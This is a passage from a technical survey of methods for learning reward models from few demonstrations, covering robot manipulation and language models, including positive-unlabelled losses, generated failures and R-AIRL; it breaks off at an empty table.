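Ordinary training would also need $L_F^{-}$, the average penalty on true failures, and nobody knows which examples those are. But the unlabelled set is a mixture of successes and failures, so its average is $L_U^{-}=\eta L_E^{-}+(1-\eta)L_F^{-}$, provided that the hidden successes resemble the expert ones. Rearranging gives

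$$(1-\eta)L_F^{-}=L_U^{-}-\eta L_E^{-}.$$

The right-hand side contains no labelled failures. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, added a floor at zero, which gives the loss that Kondoh and colleagues adopted:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nnPU}}=\eta L_E^{+}+\max\{0,\;L_U^{-}-\eta L_E^{-}\}.$$

For example, suppose two of four unlabelled examples are successes, so $\eta=0.5$. A good classifier gives 0.8 to the expert examples and to the two unlabelled successes, and 0.1 to the two failures. When an example is treated as a failure, a score of 0.8 gives a loss of 1.609 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.105. Treating all four unlabelled examples as failures therefore gives an average loss of $L_U^{-}=0.857$, nearly all of it from the two successes, which the classifier scored correctly. Subtracting $0.5\times1.609$ leaves about 0.05,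 which is half the average loss on the two real failures.

Without the floor, a flexible network could memorise the expert examples and lower its loss forever by pushing their scores closer to 1, because the loss subtracts $\eta L_E^{-}$. If the network gives the expert examples 0.99 and every unlabelled example 0.1, then $L_U^{-}$ is 0.105 and $\eta L_E^{-}$ is about 2.3, so the difference is about $-2.2$. The floor stops the second term at zero. The training procedure of Kiryo and colleagues also takes a step in the opposite direction when a batch's difference falls below the floor, which undoes some of the memorising.

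Kiryo and colleagues showed this on handwritten digits, with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. Without the floor, a flexible network's training loss fell below zero while its loss on new images rose. Adding the floor brought its final loss on new images below that of a network trained on the same 100 positives and 50 true negatives.

### From policy rollouts to mismatched pairs

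*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) introduced this loss to reward learning. Its unlabelled examples were a policy's own rollouts, which GAIL treats as negatives even when they succeed. AGILE deals with the same problem by discarding the highest-scoring rollouts.

Xu and Denil tested the reward as well as the policy. On a simulated task of lifting a banana-shaped object, they evaluated the discriminators on demonstrations and failures held out of training. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator still classified the 50 training demonstrations as successes, but fewer and fewer of the held-out ones. The positive-unlabelled version classified both sets as successes throughout and still rejected the failures. This is direct evidence that handling doubtful negatives properly can improve a reward learned from few demonstrations.

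When Xu and Denil set the proportion $\eta$ too low, the discriminator classified everything as a failure, and when they set it too high, everything was classified as a success. A value of 0.5 worked best on the lifting task. They note, however, that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations, and that the true proportion rises as the policy learns. Żołna and colleagues also used 0.5 for the correction in ORIL, without the floor.

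One advantage of mismatched pairs over rollouts is that their mixture of correct and incorrect examples doesn't change as the policy improves. But as with rollouts, nobody knows what proportion is correct. In the example above, setting $\eta$ to 0.25 would leave a penalty of about 0.45 instead of 0.05, and most of it would fall on the two correct examples.

### CounterAlign's results

CounterAlign combines two discriminators. One compares expert actions with the policy's own, as in GAIL, and the other learns from the mismatched pairs. The loss for the latter is

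$$\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{PN}}+(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{nnPU}}-\alpha_H\mathcal{H},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PN}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on expert and negative examples, $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the average entropy of the scores. The entropy term, with weight $\alpha_H$, discourages scores very close to 0 or 1, which had made the reward less useful. The reward for a step is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two discriminators' scores.

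Kondoh and colleagues started from $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action policy, and trained it without new rollouts in the environment. A critic, a network that predicts future reward, estimated how much better each expert action was than the usual choice. The policy then learned to copy the expert actions, with more weight on the better ones.

They tested the policies on LIBERO-PRO, which alters familiar simulated tasks. CounterAlign did about as well as behaviour cloning when the benchmark changed only the look of the objects or the wording of the instruction, but their results differed when it moved the objects or changed the task. The table averages the published success rates over the benchmark's four sets of tasks, and each row adds one component to the row above.

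| Training | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| Reward from the expert-or-policy discriminator | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| Mismatched pairs as negatives | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| Entropy term | 41.0% | 35.8% |
| Unlabelled pairs | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| Extra instructions for the critic (full method) | 40.8% | 41.0% |

Most of the improvement on moved objects came from the basic reward, before mismatched pairs were added. The pairs and their accompanying terms mainly helped on changed tasks, where success rose from 31.3% to 41.0%. One would expect a benefit there, since the policy has to use the instruction to identify what has changed.

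The separate contribution of the unlabelled pairs is less clear. Adding them raised success by 4.7 points on changed tasks and lowered it by 3.5 points on moved objects. The averages behind these differences each cover 400 trials, 100 per published figure, and chance could easily produce gaps of that size. Kondoh and colleagues also didn't try the obvious alternative of labelling these pairs as negatives, so the ablation shows the effect of adding them but not the value of the special loss.

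On a real two-armed robot, with between 129 and 514 demonstrations of each task, CounterAlign beat the cloned policy on all four tasks. Success at the individual steps rose from 60% to 85% for putting dishes in a rack, and from 5% to 20% for moving cutlery between bowls. Each task had only ten trials, and there was no ablation. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with about six times as much data per task as the original LIBERO, the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five, rose only from 3.93 to 4.03. Kondoh and colleagues conclude that the method is most useful when data are limited, but they didn't repeat the LIBERO tests with fewer demonstrations, and the two benchmarks differ in other ways.

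The method also needs more compute than cloning. Its additional networks raise the number of parameters in training from 3.4 billion to 12.7 billion, and training needs at least five large GPUs instead of one.

As in LangGoalIRL's ablation, the higher success on changed tasks is indirect evidence of a better reward. Kondoh and colleagues did not measure the reward's accuracy. They plotted the estimated advantage along example trajectories, where it tended to fall during mistakes and rise when the robot followed the instruction. In their survey, Liang and colleagues warn that policy gains don't show whether a reward tracks task completion.

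That warning applies especially here because of how the policy learns. The critic receives rewards only for expert actions, under their own instructions or very similar ones, and policy training uses these rewards to weight some parts of the demonstrations more than others. A reward model that gave high scores to a slipped grip could still weight the demonstrations well, because it would never score a slipped grip during policy training.

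### Counterfactual instructions for policies: CAST

A policy can learn from counterfactual instructions without a reward model, but it needs actions that carry out each instruction. The label "close the drawer" on a video of a drawer opening is useful to a reward model because the two don't match. Behaviour cloning on the same pair would teach the policy to open the drawer when told to close it. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore generates new actions to match each new instruction.

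If a demonstration shows a robot putting corn in a pot and the table also has a plate on it, a VLM might suggest "put the corn on the plate". The VLM also turns the new task into a simple command, such as "move the corn to the plate" (for robot arms, a separate model does this). A policy that can already follow simple commands then supplies the actions. This produces a positive example of a task nobody demonstrated, whereas RoboReward would pair the new instruction with the old video as a negative example.

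Glossop and colleagues explain the benefit using conditional mutual information, $I(a;g\mid o)$, which measures how much the instruction $g$ reveals about the action $a$ once the observation $o$ is known. If every picture of a closed drawer comes with "open the drawer", the instruction reveals nothing more about the action, and the policy can ignore it. If half of those pictures come with "push the box aside" and a different movement, the instruction determines which of two equally likely actions to take, which is one bit of information.

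In tests on a wheeled robot and a robot arm, the method roughly doubled both robots' success rates compared with the same kind of policy trained without the counterfactual data. On the arm, the benefit appeared when there were other objects on the table. Without them, the task was already obvious from the scene, and the two policies did about equally well.

These gains came despite many bad labels. Eleven people judged a sample of the wheeled robot's data and found that about 70% of the counterfactual labels were correct, as were 60% of the labels describing what the robot had actually done. Many of the errors in the counterfactual examples were movements that would probably have ended in a collision. The trained policy still avoided obstacles well, so its other data seem to have made up for these errors. Such errors might do more harm in a reward model, because training a policy on its rewards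 would favour behaviour that the model scores too highly.

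## Generating failures in simulation and with video models: DenseReward and FailureGen (2026)

Pairing an expert video with a new instruction, cutting it or playing it in reverse only reuses the expert's frames, so these edits can't show failures that the expert never made. For example, an expert video of a robot putting a cup on a shelf has no frames in which the robot drops the cup, closes its gripper on air or knocks over a bottle.

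D-REX's noisy rollouts contain new events, but nobody chooses which ones. Two methods from 2026 produce failures of a chosen kind. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues) makes a simulated robot fail. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala) takes the motion from a real robot's failure and uses a video model to show it in another scene.

### Making a simulated robot fail

DenseReward's program first plans a successful run. It places an object and a container at random on a table, finds a feasible grasp, and plans five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. The simulator tracks every object, so the program can mark the phases without human help. For instance, lifting begins when the object leaves the table. The program then produces a failure by disrupting one part of the run.

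| Outcome | Change to the run | Reward label over time | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | None | Rises steadily | 2,303 |
| Collision | The planner ignores obstacles | Rises until the collision, then decays | 2,511 |
| Miss | The grasp position shifts, so the gripper closes on air | Rises until the failed grasp, then decays | 2,603 |
| Fall | The arm makes random rotations while carrying the object | Rises until the drop, then decays | 2,295 |
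| Jitter | Small random noise enters the joints at every step | Scaled down for inefficient motion | 2,514 |
| Recovery | The arm collides, then follows a new plan that works | Drops at the collision, then climbs again | 255 |

Every time step gets a label between 0 and 1, so an arm that drops a cup halfway to the shelf keeps some credit at first. The labels then fall with each time step after the drop. This decay is a convention, since a cup lying on the table gets no further from the shelf.

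A spoiled run can still succeed, for example when a shifted gripper catches the object anyway, so the program checks the simulator's records. It counts a run as a miss only if the object ends up almost where it started, and as a fall only if the arm first held the object well above the table. The program discards runs that don't pass and tries again.

The reward model, like RoboReward 4B, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-4B. It receives the instruction, the current frame and two earlier ones, and outputs a word and a score. The word is "correct" while the score is steady or rising. When the score has just dropped, the word gives the reason, such as "miss", "collision" or "fall".

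### How accurate the reward is

The pipeline supplied 12,481 of the 26,579 episodes in the dataset. The rest came from RoboSuite and LIBERO, which are simulated, and from DROID, a collection of real-robot recordings. The table gives the mean absolute error on test episodes from each source.

| Model | All | Pipeline | RoboSuite | LIBERO | DROID (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseReward | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.259 |
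| RoboReward 8B | 0.230 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.431 | 0.484 |
| Robometer | 0.366 | 0.328 | 0.345 | 0.468 | 0.521 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B before training | 0.289 | 0.285 | 0.195 | 0.478 | 0.532 |

DenseReward's error on real video was about three times its overall error, and no better than the 0.25 that a constant guess of 0.5 would get on evenly spread labels. But in the two real attempts for which Fang and colleagues plotted scores, the scores fell after a missed grasp and a collision.

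The comparison with other models is less informative than it looks. On DROID, five of the seven other models had an average error above 0.5, which is worse than always answering 0.5, since that answer is never off by more than 0.5. Errors that large suggest that DenseReward's labels follow conventions the other models had never learned.

Removing all failures from the training data raised the error from 0.081 to 0.131. As in RoboReward's ablation, the test set contained similar failures. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the generated failures, because about half of the dataset's failures came from RoboSuite and DROID. Giving the model earlier frames also lowered the error, from 0.096 with none to 0.081 with two and 0.086 with three.

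### Policies trained with DenseReward

Fang and colleagues first used the reward to choose single actions. At each step, a program tried 28 small actions on a simulated arm and executed the one with the highest score. Over 15 steps, the gripper's closest approach to the object averaged 0.229 with DenseReward and 0.267 with the best competing reward. These distances are presumably in metres, like the movements, so neither reward usually brought the gripper to the object.

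They then trained a policy on LIBERO with a mixture of the simulator's success signal and the learned score:

$$r_t=r^{\text{sim}}_t+\frac{C}{T_{\max}}\,r^{\text{model}}_t,$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the maximum length of an episode. The learned score arrives once every $C=5$ steps, so it adds up to at most 1 over an episode, the same as the reward for success. Leaving discounting aside, a policy therefore can't earn more by hovering just short of the goal than by finishing. Fang and colleagues describe the results as "competitive or improved" compared with the success signal alone.

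On a real arm, adding DenseReward to a task-completion signal raised success from 6 to 8 out of 10 trials for stacking cups, and from 4 to 7 for putting a ball in a basket. Differences of that size could be due to chance. As with ReWiND, the learned reward did not have to detect completion by itself.

### The simulator's own list of failures

In their survey, Liang and colleagues warn that simulated failures inherit the simulator's "appearance, dynamics, and failure taxonomy". DenseReward, for example, generates only physical failures, such as collisions, misses and falls. It doesn't generate failures in which the arm moves well but does the wrong thing, such as carefully carrying the wrong cup to the shelf.

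*RoboFailAtlas* provides an outside test of DenseReward, with failures that came from a trained policy running in other simulators without deliberate perturbations. The researchers sorted these failures into 36 types, including misread instructions, skipped prerequisites and poor coordination between arms. On 2,951 of the policy's attempts, the released DenseReward model had a progress error of 0.336, higher than RoboReward 4B's 0.254.

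Part of that error must come from different labels, since RoboFailAtlas counts completed steps and its labels don't decay after a failure. The area under the ROC curve depends less on how the labels are defined because it uses only the order of the final scores. DenseReward reached 0.640, compared with 0.543 for RoboReward 4B and 0.748 for Robometer, which had trained on many real failures. Some of what DenseReward learned transferred, but not enough to separate successes from failures reliably. The test also used different scenes and robots, so the missing failure types may not be the only cause.

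One can extend the list of failures by adding mistakes that policies often make. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trains a video model on 35,000 simulated recordings to predict success as well as images. The recordings include near misses, in which a small error in the gripper's position makes the attempt fail. Collecting failures from real policies requires no list, but takes robot time.

### From edited images to generated video

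Image generators were first used in this field to change the scene. In *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2023) had recordings of a robot putting things into empty drawers and wanted a success detector that also worked on cluttered ones. Their method, ROSIE, found the open drawer in each frame and painted chip bags or soda cans into it, leaving the arm and the held object untouched. They edited 22,764 episodes this way and used them to fine-tune CLIP as the detector.

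They tested the detector on real attempts and measured F1, which combines the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes found. On 58 attempts with cluttered drawers, F1 rose from 0.19 to 0.45 with the added chip bags and to 0.57 with the cans as well. On empty drawers, it stayed at about 0.66. The set is small, but the results are direct evidence that augmentation improved a learned success detector, with no policy involved.

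ROSIE could not create new failures because it left the arm's movements unchanged. It also edited each frame separately, which can make painted objects inconsistent over time. Researchers now generate failures with video world models, which predict future frames from a starting image and a sequence of robot movements, so changing the movements changes what happens in the video.

### FailureGen's four stages

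Santhosh and colleagues, at NVIDIA, worked with a two-armed robot that picks up a reel of electronic components, passes it from one gripper to the other and stacks it. Their method has four stages:

1. **Adapt the world model.** They fine-tune a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos model on successful and failed recordings. Half of the time it predicts video from movements, and half of the time it predicts movements from video.
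2. **Choose donors and hosts.** Vision-capable language models mark when each failure begins and ends. A failed recording is the donor, which supplies the motion. A successful recording at the same step of the task is the host, which supplies the scene.
3. **Transfer the motion.** The program stores each movement as a change from one moment to the next, $T_t^{-1}T_{t+1}$, where $T_t$ is the gripper's position and orientation. If the donor's gripper moved three centimetres to the left and opened, the host's gripper does the same from wherever it is. The world model then generates 3.2 seconds of video.
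4. **Label and filter.** The language models label what the video shows, which may differ from what happened in the donor recording. People check the results and remove unsuitable clips.

In one example, the donor robot drops a reel outside a bin, while the host carries a blue reel safely. In the generated video, the blue reel falls onto the table in the host's scene.

The robot had 66 training recordings, 29 of them failures. Santhosh and colleagues paired 27 donors with two hosts each and generated two videos per pair. Of the 108 videos, they selected 75 that showed a failure. Of these, 69 showed the intended failure, and they labeled the other six with what had happened instead.

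### A better failure detector

They added the 75 clips to the training data of a detector that takes 1.2 seconds of video and predicts whether a failure is under way. The test recordings came from a separate session and contained 36 failures and 41 failure-free episodes. Average precision is high when moments of real failure rank near the top by the detector's score.

| Training data | Failures found (of 36) | Average precision | Clean episodes with a false alarm (of 41) |
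|---|---|---|---|
| Real, one normal moment per failing one | 21 | 0.31 | 4 |
| Real, five normal moments per failing one | 28 | 0.41 | 5 |
| Real and generated, one normal moment per failing one | 33 | 0.51 | 0 |

Adding generated clips raised average precision to 0.51, from 0.41 for the better of the two detectors trained on real data. Santhosh and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. The detectors also differed in how many normal moments they trained on and how long they trained. The two real-data detectors trained on the same 105 failing moments, but changing the other settings let one catch seven more failures. The detector trained with generated clips caught only five more than that, so further tuning on real data might close some of the gap.

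A second experiment used recordings of three other tasks and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. Adding generated videos raised accuracy in five of the six comparisons. The smaller model improved from 84.4% to 97.0% on putting a can in a drawer but stayed at 58.5% on placing tubes in a rack.

These experiments test failure detectors, not reward models. The industrial detector reports only whether something is going wrong at that moment. An arm that never moves is not dropping or missing anything, so the detector need not score it below an arm that completes the task. Santhosh and colleagues did not train a policy on its output.

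### When the video model shows a success

World models have mostly learned from successes and tend to predict them. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations and ran the altered actions. One model based on Cosmos gave 80% of the failing sequences on a set of LIBERO tasks a value above 0.5, rating them as likely to succeed. On a real robot arm, the world model Ctrl-World predicted images closer to the successful outcome for 27 of 30 failing sequences.

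Training on the executed failures and on altered runs that still succeeded reduced these figures to between 30% and 43% across four training runs, and to 10 of 30 on the real arm. In the LIBERO training run with the lowest figure, the model rated 38% of successful runs as failures, up from 31%.

This bias could produce a clip labelled "drop" in which the object never leaves the gripper. To prevent such errors, FailureGen labels each video based on what it shows.

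### Motion that no robot could make

A generated failure can also be recognisable but physically impossible, with joints that bend too far or objects that change shape. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis*, check for this more thoroughly than FailureGen does. Their method, Dream2Fix, uses Ctrl-World to generate failures in which the gripper closes late, closes weakly, stays open or reaches the wrong place. They chose these four because current world models can produce them reliably, so using a video model also limits which kinds of failure can be generated.

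Each clip has to pass four checks:

- A vision-language model compares the clip with the original success and judges whether it shows a failure without severe distortion.
- A network estimates from the images how far the gripper moved. The program rejects the clip if this differs too much from the movement given to the world model.
- Another network estimates the joint angles, and the program rejects angles outside the robot's limits and excessive speeds or accelerations.
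- A tracker follows points across the image to find flicker and objects that deform.

The checks removed 41.9% of the clips. FailureGen's reviewers removed 9.8% of the videos for the reel task and 11.2% for the other tasks, but they judged by eye. FailureGen takes its motion from real recordings, so impossible commands are less likely, but the video may still not follow them.

Li, Lei and colleagues found unusually fast joint movement in 22.2% of the generated failures and 11.4% of real demonstrations. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on the generated data to judge attempts and suggest corrections. The fine-tuned model correctly classified 95% of generated test clips and 82% of 100 real attempts as successes or failures, but the model had scored 93% on the real attempts before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model may have learned features of generated video that don't apply to real failures.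 However, the researchers had collected the real attempts as a test of failures, so a model biased toward predicting failure could have scored well. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the model's suggested corrections on these attempts from 18% to 47%.

### Learning the artefact instead of the failure

A model trained on generated failures can also learn to recognise signs of generation instead of the failures themselves. In FailureGen's reel experiment, only the failing moments of generated clips had labels, so every generated example was a failure and every normal example was real. The detector could lower its training loss by classifying generated-looking video as a failure, as LangGoalIRL's discriminator could with generated instructions. All the test video was real, so this shortcut can't have inflated the results, but it may have limited the gain.

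DenseReward has a similar weakness even though a simulator produces the motion. In its data, the arm makes random rotations before each drop and never during a success. A model could learn to lower the score when the arm twists, and then fail to detect a drop when the arm is steady. The validity checks don't prevent this, because they discard runs that were meant to fail but succeeded. Keeping those runs as successes would teach the model to track the object.

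Xu and colleagues kept such runs. They also tested whether their model could tell successes from failures when both had been altered in the same way and to the same degree. The average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.537 to 0.714, so the model had learned to do more than recognise the alteration.

### Generating successes

Generation can supply successes as well. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *SD2AIL*, built an adversarial method for learning from as little as one expert trajectory. Their discriminator is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. If $L_k$ is its error in removing noise of strength $k$ from a pair of state and action, the discriminator's score is

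$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{-L_k(s,a)},$$

and the reward is $-\log(1-D)$. An error of 0.1 at every strength gives a score of 0.90 and a reward of 2.35, while an error of 1 gives 0.37 and 0.46. The network removes noise best from data that resemble the expert's, so expert-like behaviour earns more.

The same network can start from pure noise and generate new state-action pairs. SD2AIL keeps the pairs that score above the average for real expert data and trains the discriminator on seven generated pairs for every real one. Li, Fang and colleagues measured the correlation between learned and true rewards and compared it with that of DiffAIL, an earlier method that uses a diffusion discriminator but no generated data.

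| Simulated robot | DiffAIL | SD2AIL |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.922 | 0.930 |
| Hopper | 0.774 | 0.901 |
| Walker | 0.813 | 0.923 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.818 | 0.852 |

The learned reward tracked the true one better on all four, but generation may not explain all of the improvement, because SD2AIL also trains more often on expert examples that the discriminator scores poorly. On Walker, this change alone gave a policy return of 4,907, compared with 4,557 for generation alone. Li, Fang and colleagues did not measure how each change affected the correlation separately. The filter is also circular, because the same network is used to generate the examples and to select the ones that look expert.

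Other methods generate a successful example and compare the robot's behavior with it, rather than adding it to the training set. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates a video of the finished task and rewards the robot for similarity to it. *TeViR* (2025) also bases its reward on a generated video of the whole task. *Dream2Reward* (2026) learns from successful demonstrations to predict the next small change in the scene, then compares the direction and size of the actual change with the prediction. If the robot's grip slips and the drawer stays shut when it should be sliding out, the two changes differ, so the method can lower the reward without having seen a slipped grip before.

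Generated successes need checking as much as generated failures do. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) trains robot policies on trajectories from a world model and checks the trajectories by replaying the motion. One type of policy averaged a 43% success rate over seven tasks when all its training trajectories had passed the check, 33% when 80% had passed, and 21% when 50% had passed. A reward model trained on the unverified trajectories would learn to give failed attempts high scores.

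## Expert answers as demonstrations for language models: R-AIRL and PARED (2025 and 2026)

For a language model, a demonstration is a question with an expert's written answer, sometimes including the reasoning. The text is the trajectory, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the expert's text, is behaviour cloning. Like the five drawer videos, the data contain only successes.

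Failures are easier to collect from a language model than from a robot, though, because the model can write a thousand answers to one question, while someone has to reset the robot's scene after each attempt. Researchers therefore usually take negative examples from the model's own samples, and some also alter expert answers to make them wrong. But the samples are unlabelled, and some may be as good as the expert's answer. They also differ from it in style, so a reward model can learn to separate the two groups by style instead of quality.

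### The model's own answers as negative examples

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, called this problem alignment from demonstrations. They trained GPT-2 and a small version of Gemma, using GPT-4's answers as demonstrations (about 25,600 for a harmlessness task and 42,700 for a helpfulness task). Their reward is the discriminator's $\log D-\log(1-D)$, as in the adversarial objective, but they trained the discriminator once instead of alternating between training it and training the policy.

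Sun and van der Schaar warned that a discriminator trained with the demonstrations as positives and the original model's samples as negatives may learn GPT-4's habits, such as its choice of verbs and its formatting. They proposed fine-tuning the model on the demonstrations first, then using the fine-tuned model's samples as positives. The positives and negatives then differ only in what the fine-tuning changed.

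To compare the options, they had the fine-tuned model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest learned reward. A separate, publicly available reward model then scored the chosen answers. The table shows its average scores on the harmlessness task.

| Positive examples | Negative examples | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model's samples | Original model's samples | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.33 |
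| Demonstrations | Original model's samples | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Demonstrations | Fine-tuned model's samples | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| Answers people preferred | Answers people rejected | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.06 |

When the demonstrations were used as positives, the chosen answer got worse as the number of candidates grew. Choosing at random would have left quality unchanged, so these rewards favoured worse answers. Imitating GPT-4's level of quality can't explain the decline, because GPT-4's own answers scored 1.70.

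Just as D-REX assumes that less noise means better behaviour, this remedy assumes that fine-tuning made the answers better. It therefore also treats anything else that fine-tuning changed, including some of GPT-4's style, as good. If the fine-tuning worked, the method can supply as many positives as needed, however few demonstrations there are.

The ideal reward for separating these two sets doesn't even need training, since both models can compute the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$:

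$$r(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{fine-tuned}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{original}}(y\mid x).$$

This version did slightly better, with 2.38 for the best of 50, but it needs two or three language models in memory at once.

### R-AIRL: labelling text by its final answer

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the demonstrations as positive examples but changed how they labeled everything else. Their method, R-AIRL, checks whether the model's final answer matches the expert's. For example, a question might ask how much a baker earns after making 12 rolls, eating 3 and selling the rest for $2 each. If the expert's answer is $18, R-AIRL checks whether the model's final answer is also $18.

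| Text | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "12 − 3 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18. Answer: 18" | Expert | Positive |
| "Nine rolls are left at $2 each. Answer: 18" | Policy | Positive |
| "12 × 2 = 24. Answer: 24" | Policy | Negative |
| "12 + 3 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18. Answer: 18" | Expert, altered | Negative |

Both classes now contain expert-style text and policy text, so recognising the writer is not enough to predict the label. LangGoalIRL achieved the same balance with its generated instructions.

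For arithmetic questions, a program makes the altered examples by flipping operators, shifting numbers slightly, or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For medical and scientific multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT-5.2 writes plausible reasoning that leads to each wrong option. The labels are still imperfect, because an attempt that reaches the correct answer through a mistake counts as a positive.

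Fanconi and colleagues tested these choices on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with human-written solutions. Each row after the second adds a kind of altered example. The second-to-last column gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using the reward to choose among 16 attempts. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve for separating correct attempts from incorrect ones by their reward.

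| Training examples | Policy accuracy | Gain from choosing by reward | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All expert text positive, all policy text negative | 31% | 4 | 0.62 |
| Policy text labelled by final answer | 56% | 8 | 0.77 |
| Numbers shifted | 58% | 10 | 0.78 |
| Numbers swapped | 56% | 15 | 0.84 |
| Operators flipped | 56% | 18 | 0.85 |

Labelling by final answer improved both the reward and the policy. Adding the altered examples improved the reward further, from 0.77 to 0.85, but the policy trained on it stayed at 56%, so measuring only the policy would have missed this improvement. With all the alterations in use, the correlation between reward and correct formatting also fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

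### Rewarding single steps

R-AIRL's critic can output a score at every token. Let $D(y_t)$ be the critic's estimate of the probability that the text is a positive example, given the text up to token $y_t$. The reward at that token is again $\log D-\log(1-D)$.

The individual steps have no labels, so every token gets the label of the whole text. A correct opening counts as negative when the attempt goes wrong later, but the same opening also appears in successful attempts. If seven in ten texts that begin "12 − 3 = 9" are positive, the loss at that point is smallest at $D=0.7$, which gives a reward of 0.85. If only one in ten is positive after the next step, the reward there falls to −2.2. The reward thus estimates how likely the attempt is to end well, and a sudden fall suggests a mistake.

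Fanconi and colleagues compared scoring every token, scoring every fifteenth token and scoring only the last one. When training the policy, they averaged the token rewards over each attempt, compared the averages within a group of eight attempts, and gave every token in an attempt the same credit, so the policy gets no direct signal about which step was wrong. The table shows accuracy for one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

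| Training | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Science and other subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Medicine (MedReason) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| R-AIRL, last token | 85.8% | 48.5% | 67.1% |
| R-AIRL, every 15 tokens | 78.8% | 50.6% | 66.3% |
| R-AIRL, every token | 38.4% | 43.8% | 67.6% |
| Reward for the correct answer | 89.0% | 53.5% | 69.2% |

The last-token version beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine pairings of three models with three datasets. Scoring every token sometimes made training unstable, which Fanconi and colleagues attribute to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens.

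A simple reward for reaching the correct answer did better than R-AIRL in all nine cases. Fanconi and colleagues describe this reward as needing an external verifier, and R-AIRL as needing only demonstrations. On questions with one right answer, the difference is small, because the expert's answer can be used to check the model's. The learned reward is more useful on new questions, which have no expert answer to check against.

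### Choosing between attempts and finding errors

Using the learned reward to choose the best of 16 attempts improved accuracy in 26 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and scoring frequency. The policy that had collapsed to 38.4% gained the most, 17.4 points, but remained well below the fine-tuned model. A reward trained on one dataset also helped on others. Eighteen tests used rewards from two other models, trained on the same dataset or a different one, to choose among a fine-tuned model's answers. Accuracy rose in all 18, by 1.9 to 13.0 points.

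Choosing the most common final answer takes less compute than choosing by reward, and it needs no reward model. The table compares the two methods on GSM8K, using answers from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and the last-token reward.

| Attempts per question | Most common answer | Highest reward | Vote weighted by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.4% | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| 5 | 81.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| 16 | 85.7% | 81.4% | 86.5% |

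The reward helps most when there are only two or three attempts to vote on. With 16 attempts, it adds less than a point over a plain vote.

To test whether the reward can be used to find errors, Fanconi and colleagues altered one number or operator in each of a set of correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the largest fall in reward. With every token scored, the best model's largest fall was within one token of the error 66% of the time, against 12% by chance. Scoring in blocks of 15 tokens gave 86%, but chance would give 56%. The critic had also been trained on the same kinds of errors. For mistakes that a model made itself, the paper has only individual examples, in which the reward fell at the first wrong step.

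### PARED: a reward with eight inputs

A critic that reads every word can find countless differences between an expert and a model. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, limited what their reward could see. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers:

- helpfulness and harmlessness, each scored by a larger language model, Gemma 3 27B;
- the proportions of five topics, computed from the words in the answer;
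- length in tokens.

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products in pairs:

$$D(z)=\sigma\big(w\cdot P_2(z)+b\big),$$

where $z$ holds the eight numbers and $P_2(z)$ the resulting 44 terms. The reward is $\log D(z)$. Training has to set only 44 weights and a constant, and anyone can read the weights to see what the reward favours.

Few inputs suit few demonstrations because they limit memorisation. Two answers with the same eight numbers always get the same score, so the model can't store a demonstration's exact wording and reject everything else. With 250 demonstrations there are more than five for each adjustable number, whereas a fine-tuned language model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers. (Five demonstrations would still be too few. Forty-five numbers can usually fit any labelling of ten examples, and only a penalty on large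 weights would then limit the fit.)

The drawback is that the reward depends only on the eight numbers, so a false statement that Gemma doesn't detect won't lower it. In PARED, much of the reward's quality depends on the choice of features and the model that scores them, rather than on the demonstrations.

### Five hundred demonstrations or four thousand

Wiliński and colleagues tested PARED on conversations in which the same question needs different answers for adults and children. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, half for each audience. The researchers gave each audience its own discriminator and refitted both on recent answers while the policy trained. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the trained model's answer to the original Qwen2.5-3B's, excluding ties.

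| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
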